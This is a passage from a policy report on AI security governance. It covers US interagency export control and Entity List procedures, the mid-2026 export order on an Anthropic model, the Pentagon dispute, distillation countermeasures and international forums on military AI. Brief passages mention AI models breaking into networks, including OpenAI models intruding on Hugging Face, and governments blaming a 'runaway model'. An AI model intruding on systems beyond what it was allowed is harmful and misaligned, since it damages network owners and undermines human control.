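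| Police and prosecutors | Bank transfers, messages and witnesses in particular cases | Crimes nobody has reported |
| Armed forces | Which abilities would matter in a battle | What the newest commercial models can do, until they try them |
| Testing institutes | What a model can do under controlled conditions | Who will use it, and for what |

The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 was issued before the relevant information had been brought together. The Commerce Department had a report that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic could test whether weaker models did the same things, and later showed that they did, but it says the department's letter contained no details of the concern. The government's own testers at CAISI, who work in the same department as the export control officials, eventually agreed that the safeguards were strong. It is not publicly known whether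 anyone consulted them before the order was issued.

The September joint advisory on distillation had a smaller gap of the same kind. It listed several American models as sources for DeepSeek's R1, although they were released after R1. Anyone at the companies could have caught this mistake by checking the release dates.

Trade officials can also lack the military judgement needed to recognise a worrying order. An official who knows only the size of an order would see no reason to question a single server with eight chips, but one analyst thought that was enough to adapt an open model for autonomous weapons.

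Sometimes an agency has the information it needs and doesn't act on it. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, since 2024. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*, citing Axios, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, received a classified memo in the spring of 2026. The memo warned him about a relationship between Nvidia's then chief executive and a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of spying for China. China has denied the allegation. Commerce didn't put Megaspeed on its Entity List until late November, so a lack of information cannot explain the last months of the delay.

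### How American departments review an export licence

The oldest formal channel between these bodies is the review of export licences. An exporter applies to the Commerce Department's BIS, which has nine days to pass the application to the Defense, State and Energy departments. Defense considers military use, State considers relations with the buyer's country, and Energy considers nuclear risks. Under an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995, each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and BIS treats a failure to reply as approval.

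If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials chaired by someone from Commerce. The chair listens to the others and then decides alone. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote. It can appeal again to the cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. The process is supposed to end within 90 days.

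If Commerce wants to approve the sale of 10,000 chips to a Chinese company and Defense objects, the chair can approve it anyway. Defense can appeal, but each of the four departments has one vote, so it must persuade both State and Energy to get a majority. An appeal also takes up an assistant secretary's time, so Defense will probably appeal only the sales it fears most. Every department can make its case, but Commerce keeps most of the power.

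Another committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury joining "where appropriate". A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

On 13 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained publicly about the delay over Megaspeed. According to Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, he said the Treasury, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing the company for months, "but Commerce has the pen". (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The trade representative has no seat on the committee. State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of the five votes if the Treasury was taking part. If it was not, State and Defense would have had only two of four. So Commerce's colleagues may have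 had the votes to overrule it, but either nobody forced a vote or the result had no effect. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the list, and that seems to have mattered more than the number of votes against it.

Commerce listed Megaspeed ten days after Bessent spoke. President Trump said Lutnick may have delayed the listing to avoid an escalation with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, which summarises a South China Morning Post story. If so, the departments disagreed over policy, and more information would not have settled it.

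### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Licence review covers only items that need a licence, and a new American model usually does not need one. A 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up two further channels between the government and AI companies.

The order gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to stop several teams from scanning the same software for the same flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs should go out first. The Treasury has relevant experience to lead this work because it already deals with the cybersecurity of banks, which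 are among the first targets of criminals. The order also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

The other channel is early access to new models. The White House's executive order on AI gave agency heads 60 days to develop tests of models' hacking skills, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for working with developers (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Developers would share such models up to 30 days before giving other partners access (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

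Trump had been due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, says this was reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. BGR calls the signed version scaled back, but Pompilio found the signed text nearly identical to a draft leaked in May.

The June dispute over Fable 5 tested the idea of voluntary review before the framework existed. A law firm's article on Mondaq reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The company released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, and three days later Commerce imposed its controls. The same article says Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, which is too little time to build a check on users' nationality or to show officials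 that they have misread a test result.

The law firm doubts that a review is really voluntary if the government can respond to an unwelcome release with export controls. That doubt is reasonable, but a company could also conclude from June that cooperation gives little protection, since Anthropic had cooperated and still lost its product for eighteen days. Companies would have a better reason to take part if a framework promised them a fixed period to answer any concern found during the review, except in an emergency.

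### Testing institutes, and how the European Union divides the work

Britain and the United States both house their AI testing institutes in civilian departments. Britain's AISI is part of the science and technology ministry. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, so ministers, armed forces and companies in both countries can base their arguments on the same figures.

AISI also gives the secret services access to AI models. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through the institute. This spares each agency from making its own deal with the company, and the body with the most experience of testing models handles the access. But it leaves British agencies dependent on an American company, and therefore on the American government. The June order, which barred every foreign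 national from Mythos 5, would have cut off any British official relying on that model.

The European Union separates civilian AI rules from security far more sharply. Its AI Act puts the makers of general-purpose models under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. Makers of the most capable models must test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 lists the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident. The act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

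Each government also decides on its own exporters' licence applications, although all members use the same control list. A government that wants to allow a sale that another member has refused must first consult that member, but can then go ahead.

If someone stole the weights of a French company's model, the AI Office in Brussels should hear about it. But the agencies able to identify the thief answer to 27 national governments, and the office cannot make them share what they know. European law gives companies a clearer duty to report such thefts than US law does, but US intelligence agencies, trade officials and model testers all answer to one president.

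### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American departments under the same president treated Anthropic both as a danger and as an essential supplier. In early 2026 the Pentagon was renegotiating its contract with the company and wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Katz reports that Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon cut the company off, labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told its contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued several agencies in early March, and the litigation was still going on that summer.

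Congress created the power to exclude risky suppliers mainly to deal with companies through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Nobody accused Anthropic of that. The department argues that a supplier who can forbid lawful uses may fail the armed forces when they need it. The worry is legitimate, because an army has to know in advance what its equipment will do. But the usual response to a supplier whose terms don't suit is to buy elsewhere, and telling every contractor to drop the company goes much further.

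By April the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview anyway, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while its lawyers argued in court that those tools threatened national security. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff to discuss the government's use of the model.

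In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) traces the loss to Commerce's export controls rather than the Pentagon's label. The order was not aimed at NSA staff, who are all American citizens. They lost the model because Anthropic withdrew it from everybody. An official quoted second-hand in the article said the agency's "red teams", who attack the government's own networks to find weak points, had access only through Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. They apparently had no separate agreement that would have survived the order.

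Two people familiar with the matter said the agency may have had limited uses for the model and could perhaps keep earlier versions, so the damage may have been small. Still, the agency that protects the government's secret networks lost a tool because of a control meant to protect national security, in the same month that the president ordered departments to strengthen their cyber defences.

### A rule its own department disowned

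The November rule on rented chips put the disagreement between departments on the record. BIS itself announced that the 132-page rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although it was issued in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called this distancing unprecedented and a possible sign that coordination on export controls had broken down, UA.News reports. Involving the Treasury makes sense because it has long experience of tracing money and ownership through shell companies. But BIS has to judge licence applications, investigate breaches and answer questions about the rule, such as those from data-centre operators about the 17 February deadline, even though its department has announced that it did not write the text.

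The departments' public statements about what China may buy are also inconsistent, so a supplier could not tell from them which chips the government wanted to keep from China. Bessent said the president had made it very clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Yet the administration had approved hundreds of thousands of sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has much more memory. A week later, Bessent said no further limits were needed on sales of older Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

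### Secrets that officials cannot pass on

Some obstacles to cooperation would remain even if every department agreed on the aim. An intelligence agency that learns of a plan to steal a model's weights may be unable to warn the company, because the warning could reveal the source. The company's security staff may lack the security clearance to hear it, and many researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens who cannot normally get clearance.

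Agencies usually share classified intelligence with companies by briefing a few cleared employees, and Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, wants AI companies to receive more of these briefings. A briefing helps most when the employee can act on it without explaining why, for example by moving the model weights or cancelling a contractor's access. It helps much less when hundreds of engineers have to change how they work, because the employee cannot tell them the reason. Agencies therefore often write a second version of a report with the sources removed. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI can be shared without restriction, which made it useful to every provider and reseller, but it leaves out the evidence outsiders would need to check it.

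Secrecy also makes it easy to get things wrong. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One reports that a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of the networks' security. Few people hold clearances like Warner's, and journalists and the public could not check either account.

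The tests for covered frontier models may add to this problem. The entry for *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes them as classified, though this comes from a machine-written summary that no editor had reviewed. Hiding the test questions may be justified, since developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them, but secrecy about the threshold is harder to justify because a company that doesn't know where it lies cannot tell whether its next model will cross it.

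### Sharing between rivals

Companies can learn from one another without secret intelligence. Suppose a distiller opens 300 accounts at each of four providers and pays for all of them with the same few dozen cards. If each provider investigates only when a group of linked accounts passes 500, none will act. If the providers compared card details, they would find 1,200 linked accounts. The September advisory recommended this kind of comparison across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

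The providers could find shared cards without showing each other their customers' card numbers. Each would turn the numbers into codes with the same secret key, and matching codes would reveal a shared card. Codes made without a key could be reversed, because there are few enough valid card numbers for a computer to try them all. A trusted third party could hold the key and do the matching, which would also keep the companies from learning how many customers their rivals have.

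Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing customer information, because regulators get suspicious when the biggest firms in a market do so. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed much of that worry for ordinary hacking. It protects companies from antitrust claims and many lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, though Congress has renewed it only for short periods since September 2025. The act does not treat conduct as a cyber threat if it only breaches consumer terms of service. This exclusion protects people who break a website's terms, but it could also leave much distillation outside the act. Using stolen cards and repeatedly evading bans go beyond a breach of terms, so those parts of a campaign have a better chance of qualifying. Congress could remove the doubt by naming large-scale distillation in the act, but it would need to define the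 practice narrowly, or companies could use it as an excuse to pool information on academics and small competitors.

Liability discourages reports to the government as well. A company that admits to losing model weights gives evidence to customers, investors and regulators who may take it to court, while one that stays silent will probably never be found out. Anthropic's proposal to make unauthorised copying of weights a reportable incident would give every developer the same duty to report. A reporting law works better if the government cannot use the report itself to punish the company, though it should still be able to punish the carelessness that led to the theft if other evidence proves it.

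Commercial interest affects what companies choose to report. The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models, but also develops competing ones. There is no public evidence that Amazon had any motive other than security, but an official who receives such a warning should still have a neutral body reproduce the finding. CAISI could do this in days.

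The government cannot leave the level of protection to each company's judgement if slowing down to improve security puts a company behind its rivals. Most of the bodies in the table would need to contribute to a required security level. The NSA knows how the best foreign hackers work, and NIST keeps the catalogue of controls that RAND's third security level draws on. A civilian regulator could write the requirement, and NSA red teams could test the laboratories as they test government networks. The companies might resist this testing because it would let an intelligence agency into systems that hold millions of people's conversations. The testers could use a copy of the network with the customer data removed, but they would then miss weaknesses in how the real system is run.

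### Settling roles in advance

Many countries have no committee like the American one. *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, published in 2024 by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that most national AI policies leave out security and defence or barely mention them. Its advice is mainly about procedure. A state should write down the mandate, powers and limits of each public body and the circumstances in which they apply. One agency should coordinate the rest. Working groups should include military officers, AI developers, lawyers and ethicists, and a network of outside experts should be on call. Each objective in the strategy needs a responsible official, a timetable and a way to measure progress.

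The guidelines also suggest that a state consider publishing a version of its strategy and keeping a fuller one classified. They cover emergency response, including a designated team, a record of incidents, and exercises to test the plan.

Before June 2026, officials from Commerce, the NSA and CAISI could have spent an afternoon with one AI company rehearsing what to do if the government wanted to stop foreigners using a model. The company would have told them that it couldn't check nationality, and the NSA could have asked for an agreement that preserved its own access. Somebody would also have asked how much notice to give.

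Written roles would have helped less with Megaspeed. The United States already has a committee with defined members and voting rules, and the listing stalled because senior people disagreed. UNIDIR's guidelines are not binding, and no document on procedure can make a president choose between trade talks and chip controls. But procedure can bring the disagreement into the open sooner. If any member of the Entity List committee could demand a vote within 30 days, and an unresolved case then went to the president automatically, as licence appeals are meant to, no department could delay a listing by doing nothing. The president could still decide to wait, but Congress would know that he was responsible for the delay.

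### Whether security bodies crowd out civilian oversight

Closer cooperation gives security agencies more influence over a technology that hundreds of millions of people use for ordinary purposes. McDermott describes the June order as moving American AI policy towards national security. The Mondaq article argues that the government wants unrestricted use of AI for itself, including for war, while limiting what foreigners can use. Critics fear that the people who judge how dangerous a model is will also want to exploit it.

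The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is their best evidence. The company refused to let its model be used for mass domestic surveillance, and the department responded by trying to cut it off from military business. If the department also decided which models were safe to release, a company might give way on surveillance to get its next product approved. The same conflict of interest could arise inside the clearinghouse. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to leave a flaw unrepaired for use abroad even when repairing it would protect American networks.

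Secrecy makes such conflicts hard to detect, and no judge has examined Commerce's reasons for the June order.

Defenders of a larger security role answer that civilians cannot judge foreign theft or military use without intelligence, and that excluding security agencies would lead to worse decisions. This is correct but incomplete. They can also point out that the most disruptive decision of 2026, the June order, came from a civilian department, and that another civilian department leads the clearinghouse. Civilian control did not make the order careful or open. It also did not keep commercial interests from influencing the Megaspeed case, if reports that Lutnick resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China are accurate.

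The danger therefore depends less on which department is involved than on whether anyone outside it can see and overturn its decisions. Security agencies can supply evidence while a civilian official holds the power to approve or forbid a model. That official can give public reasons and put any secret evidence in an annex for judges and for members of Congress with clearances. American courts already read classified evidence in private in some terrorism and surveillance cases. One weakness of this method is that the company may never see the evidence against it, and so may be unable to respond to it. Allowing a lawyer with a clearance to act for the company would partly fix this.

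Legislators have begun to seek answers about Megaspeed. Financial Express reports that two senior Democrats in Congress told Lutnick to preserve his records on Nvidia export decisions. They did so only after the press revealed the intelligence warning he had received in the spring. Financial Express also reports, citing CBS News, that Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December 2026.

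## What can governments agree with allies, rivals and states that feel shut out?

The United States can write its chip rules alone but needs other governments to make them work. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Police in Singapore control who may inspect a warehouse there. Laboratories in China publish the strongest open models.

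### Common lists among allies

The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states meet in Vienna, is the main body in which exporting countries agree what to control. It keeps one list of munitions and one of dual-use goods. The dual-use list has nine categories, including electronics, computers, and sensors and lasers, and defines each item by technical parameters, so licensing officers in Tokyo and Rome apply the same criteria to the same machine. Government experts review proposed changes during the year, and a plenary adopts them, usually in December. Each government then writes the changes into its own law.

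The arrangement has no power over particular sales. Members decide on licence applications themselves and tell one another about certain approvals and refusals afterwards. If one member refuses to license a sensitive item and another approves essentially the same sale within three years, the second member should notify the others within 60 days, by which time the goods may have arrived.

Any change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control lists needs consensus, so any of the 42 members can block it. That includes Russia, which most of the others have been trying to keep from getting advanced technology since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China is not a member. The American performance thresholds for AI chips have never been on the common list, so exporters in other member states have to observe them only if their own government copies the rule or American law applies to their product.

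Governments that want to move faster can agree on controls in a smaller group, and each then enacts them at home. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding on chip-making machines. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. Nearly all the leading makers of these machines are based in the three countries, so they could act without agreement among all 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on quantum computers and some chip-making tools, and rewarded allies with equivalent controls by waiving the licence for exports to them.

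An agreement among a small group of countries works only if its members make nearly everything that matters. That is true of chip-making machines but not of AI models, because no group of American allies can restrict what Chinese laboratories publish.

Under Wassenaar, one member's objection can stop a control. The Western allies had a stronger body during the Cold War, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which started work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and one objection could stop the sale.

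Western estimates in the 1980s commonly put Soviet computers and microelectronics five to ten years behind the West's. COCOM, the Western committee that coordinated export controls, probably accounts for part of that lag, but nobody can say how much, because Soviet planners were bad at producing computers anyway. Some controlled technology also got through. In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, sold the Soviet Union milling machines with Norwegian controllers, which helped its shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. In the late 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member. COCOM closed in 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed.

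Woodward and Rogoyski see the AI Diffusion Rule as a descendant of this system, but point out that COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted access to a running service. Allies could help stop a milling machine at a port, but they had no part in the June order and lost access along with everyone else.

### What the United States and China have put in writing

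After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that at the UN Security Council that month the American representative firmly rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. The US government is evidently willing to discuss AI risks with China directly but not to let an international organisation manage them.

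Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

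The missing text matters because "involved" is vague. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approved the software a year ago. Without agreed wording, neither government can show that the other has broken its promise.

The United States and China have made a written commitment before. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. A year later the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain and France have publicly accepted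 the principle, so they probably objected to the wording or the forum.

The incident channel may be more useful than the statements about human control. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had reached a Chinese ministry instead, its security staff would have seen an attack from American addresses and could not have told it from espionage. A quick message through the channel, naming the addresses and explaining how to block the models, might have prevented retaliation.

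A government caught hacking could also abuse the channel by blaming a runaway model. A notice would therefore need details the other side can check against its own records, such as the time the intrusion began and the accounts involved, and the intrusion would have to stop. Researchers could draft a format for these notices before officials have to use it. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have run an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Afina reports that participants in the UN research institute's consultations praised it.

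### Whether rivals would cooperate against armed groups

A state that steals a rival's technology can still agree with that rival to keep it from others. The Soviet Union ran a large campaign to acquire Western technology during the Cold War, yet it negotiated the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States and helped found the group of nuclear exporters formed after India's 1974 test. In 2004 the Security Council, including China and Russia, unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups and to maintain export controls for that purpose.

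The US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear an armed group with an AI-designed virus, since an epidemic would reach both countries. Resolution 1540 already forbids helping such a group make biological weapons, so the two governments could agree on what the resolution requires of AI companies without negotiating a new treaty.

The shared interest is weaker outside biology. Both governments use hacking for espionage, so neither would readily give up tools that armed groups also want. States also disagree about which groups to exclude. For example, Ukraine has reportedly helped a sanctioned Syrian group, and Iran has reportedly helped its allies.

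Open models are the hardest to agree on, because a ban on publishing dangerous ones would fall mainly on Chinese companies, whose open releases win them customers abroad, while American companies would keep selling closed models. Chinese officials could fairly see this as another American trade restriction. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think China might restrict future releases itself if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Such an attack would probably change Chinese policy more than American requests have.

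### What other states have asked for

Afina describes five regional consultations, held in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, with some participants online. The Latin American meeting also covered policing and organised crime, because many armed forces in the region deal with both.

Participants proposed several measures against transfers to armed groups:

- agreements in which buyers promise how they will use a system
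- technical means of tracing it afterwards
- licences graded by the risk of misuse and onward transfer

They doubted that companies had thought through these risks. Large technology firms often have some policy on responsible use, but specialised defence companies may not, and nobody has written an authoritative guide to what international law requires of either. Companies also usually sign contracts in peacetime, before anyone knows how a war might change the product's use.

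Participants also worried about supply chains, because a state that buys a military AI system from abroad has to trust the supplier's data, software and hardware, and may depend on the supplier for repairs. They wanted governments to test foreign systems before buying them and to maintain them at home where possible. The poorer states that most need such tests often cannot afford the staff or equipment, so participants suggested an international guideline that any buyer could use.

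Participants in every region raised unequal capacity. Afina calls it a structural feature of AI governance, because states with little expertise, data or computing power have less choice about which rules they can apply. These are participants' opinions, but they explain why Nairobi and Washington view a request to control AI exports differently. A government with few chips sees it as a request to use scarce staff to keep others from getting technology it has barely obtained itself.

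Russia has used this resentment at the UN. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution calling for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposing a monopoly by a few companies and states. CNews gives the vote as 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, so fewer than half of the participating states supported it. The text excludes military uses. CNews's account relies on a Russian diplomat, who says Western states objected mainly to the provisions on sharing technology.

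### What an assurance of access would cost

The order that shut down Fable 5 gave states without their own frontier laboratories a specific grievance. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that it turned the theoretical risk of losing access into a demonstrated one, because users in allied countries had no published criteria to consult and usually no remedy in their contracts. They report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Attackers could still use open models or register accounts under false names, so a state could lose its best defensive tools while facing attackers with nearly the same abilities.

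Satellite navigation is a close precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. If allies would not rely on American promises about GPS, they have even less reason to rely on promises about AI, which belongs to private companies.

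Almost no country can afford to build a rival to the leading AI models. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a country that matched the leaders once would need to spend about 14 times as much (2.4³) to match them again three years later. A single cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper forms of independence.

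| Measure | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Servers at home that run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign model |
| Legal control of national data and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million a model | Neglect by foreign companies |
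| Testers and trained operators | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Buying systems nobody can judge |

They also advise organisations to use two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to store an open model's weights locally. At about $25,000 each, the 64 chips needed to run a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost $1.6 million. Serving a whole government and paying people to maintain the system would cost more. The open model would also be less capable than the best closed models, so a government relying on it during a suspension would have to accept weaker defences.

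Britain has made this kind of investment and remains exposed. It has a strong testing institute and has committed £2 billion to public computing, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining problem is diplomatic. They want dependent states to negotiate for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies, and continued access for bodies that defend essential services.

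These assurances would limit the US government's freedom to act. If it had to consult 20 allies for a month before restricting a model, a real danger could spread in the meantime, and one of the allies might leak the plan. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but officials would be tempted to call every case an emergency. Keeping a copy of the closed model in an allied government's data centre would be a firmer guarantee, but it would add another place where someone could steal the weights.

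Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown it works, though they admit that they are generalising from a single case. The June order lasted only 18 days, arguably too short to cause a national emergency, and commercial pressure may discourage another. Their case for a fallback does not depend on another order, since a provider could also go bankrupt or suffer a long outage.

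### What each forum can decide

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes the many forums inside and outside the UN where governments discuss AI and security. Few of these forums can stop a transfer of AI technology.

| Forum | How it decides | The most it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with a veto for five states | Duties that bind every state, such as an arms embargo |
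| UN General Assembly | Majority vote | Recommendations, reports and meetings |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Consensus of those attending | Treaty rules for states that accept them |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Consensus of 42 states | Common control lists |
| REAIM summits | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Voluntary principles |
| UNIDIR's roundtable | Makes no decisions for states | Shared advice and contacts |
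| US-China dialogue | Agreement of two governments | Whatever both will honour |

The first three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) were held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 states attending in A Coruña endorsed the outcome on the day. *A Coruña Declaration*, published by Spain's foreign ministry, now lists 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine, but only four African and three Latin American states. More than 60 states had endorsed the Seoul text. The A Coruña declaration was the first REAIM document with neither American nor Chinese support, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies.

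The REAIM (2026) text is voluntary. It calls on states to keep humans responsible, test systems before use, keep audit trails and designate an official for military AI. It also suggests exchanging information on national policies and considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It does not cover export controls, and it mentions terrorist groups only as a threat to the integrity of military data. An army could follow the text in full while its suppliers sold the same system to a militia's agent. The next summit, in Nairobi in April 2027, is meant to move from broad commitments to practice, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026).

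The UN's own process started in December 2024 with General Assembly resolution 79/239, its first on military AI. The resolution named proliferation to non-state actors as a risk and encouraged states to voluntarily share knowledge with developing countries. In committee, 165 states voted for the draft and only Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution asked the secretary-general for a report on states' views, which he published as *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025).

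In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, and this time the United States voted against. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear of "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The resolution's only decisions were to hold a three-day meeting and have officials summarise it.

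That meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the week after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States did not attend and that Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Proposals ranged from a treaty banning AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information, and participants agreed only that more talks would be useful. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could grow into a permanent forum, though the great powers' reluctance would probably make that difficult. In October the United States told an Assembly committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss the subject, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

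The talks on autonomous weapons show how much the voting rule affects the result. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly backed a non-binding call for negotiations on rules, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, which lets a few military powers weaken any text that might bind them. A month after the Assembly vote, its members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

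UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) brings companies and researchers into these discussions, which gives diplomats access to what companies know. It identified six priorities for governing military AI, including building knowledge, building trust and the role of humans. However, RAISE cannot make a company turn down a customer, and Microsoft helps to fund the UNIDIR programme that convenes it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a road map for the UN, proposes a regular UN platform that would begin with principles and practical measures to build confidence, and might later develop them into voluntary norms.

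### Promises that others can check

Arms control has depended on things inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can examine a model's weights and show, in a way all experts accept, whether the model will cause harm. Fujimoto and Benz therefore think full arms control may be premature, and favour starting with openness and cooperation.

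Incident notices are a good place to start because a victim can often check them. The 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents came within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which Swedish monitors had detected before Moscow admitted it. A government that concealed an AI agent's attack on a foreign network would also risk discovery, because the victim would have its own logs. When weights are stolen, however, the victim may have nothing to check.

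States could also agree to refuse exports for certain end uses, such as target-selection software for a group under a UN arms embargo, and record their refusals in a shared register. If a German official refused a dealer, a Turkish official could see the entry before approving the same dealer's next order. Wassenaar members already exchange some refusals, and a wider register could include non-members. The register would show only whether officials had kept their promise on paper, so somebody would still need to visit buyers after delivery. It would also not help control open models, because there is no buyer for officials to refuse.

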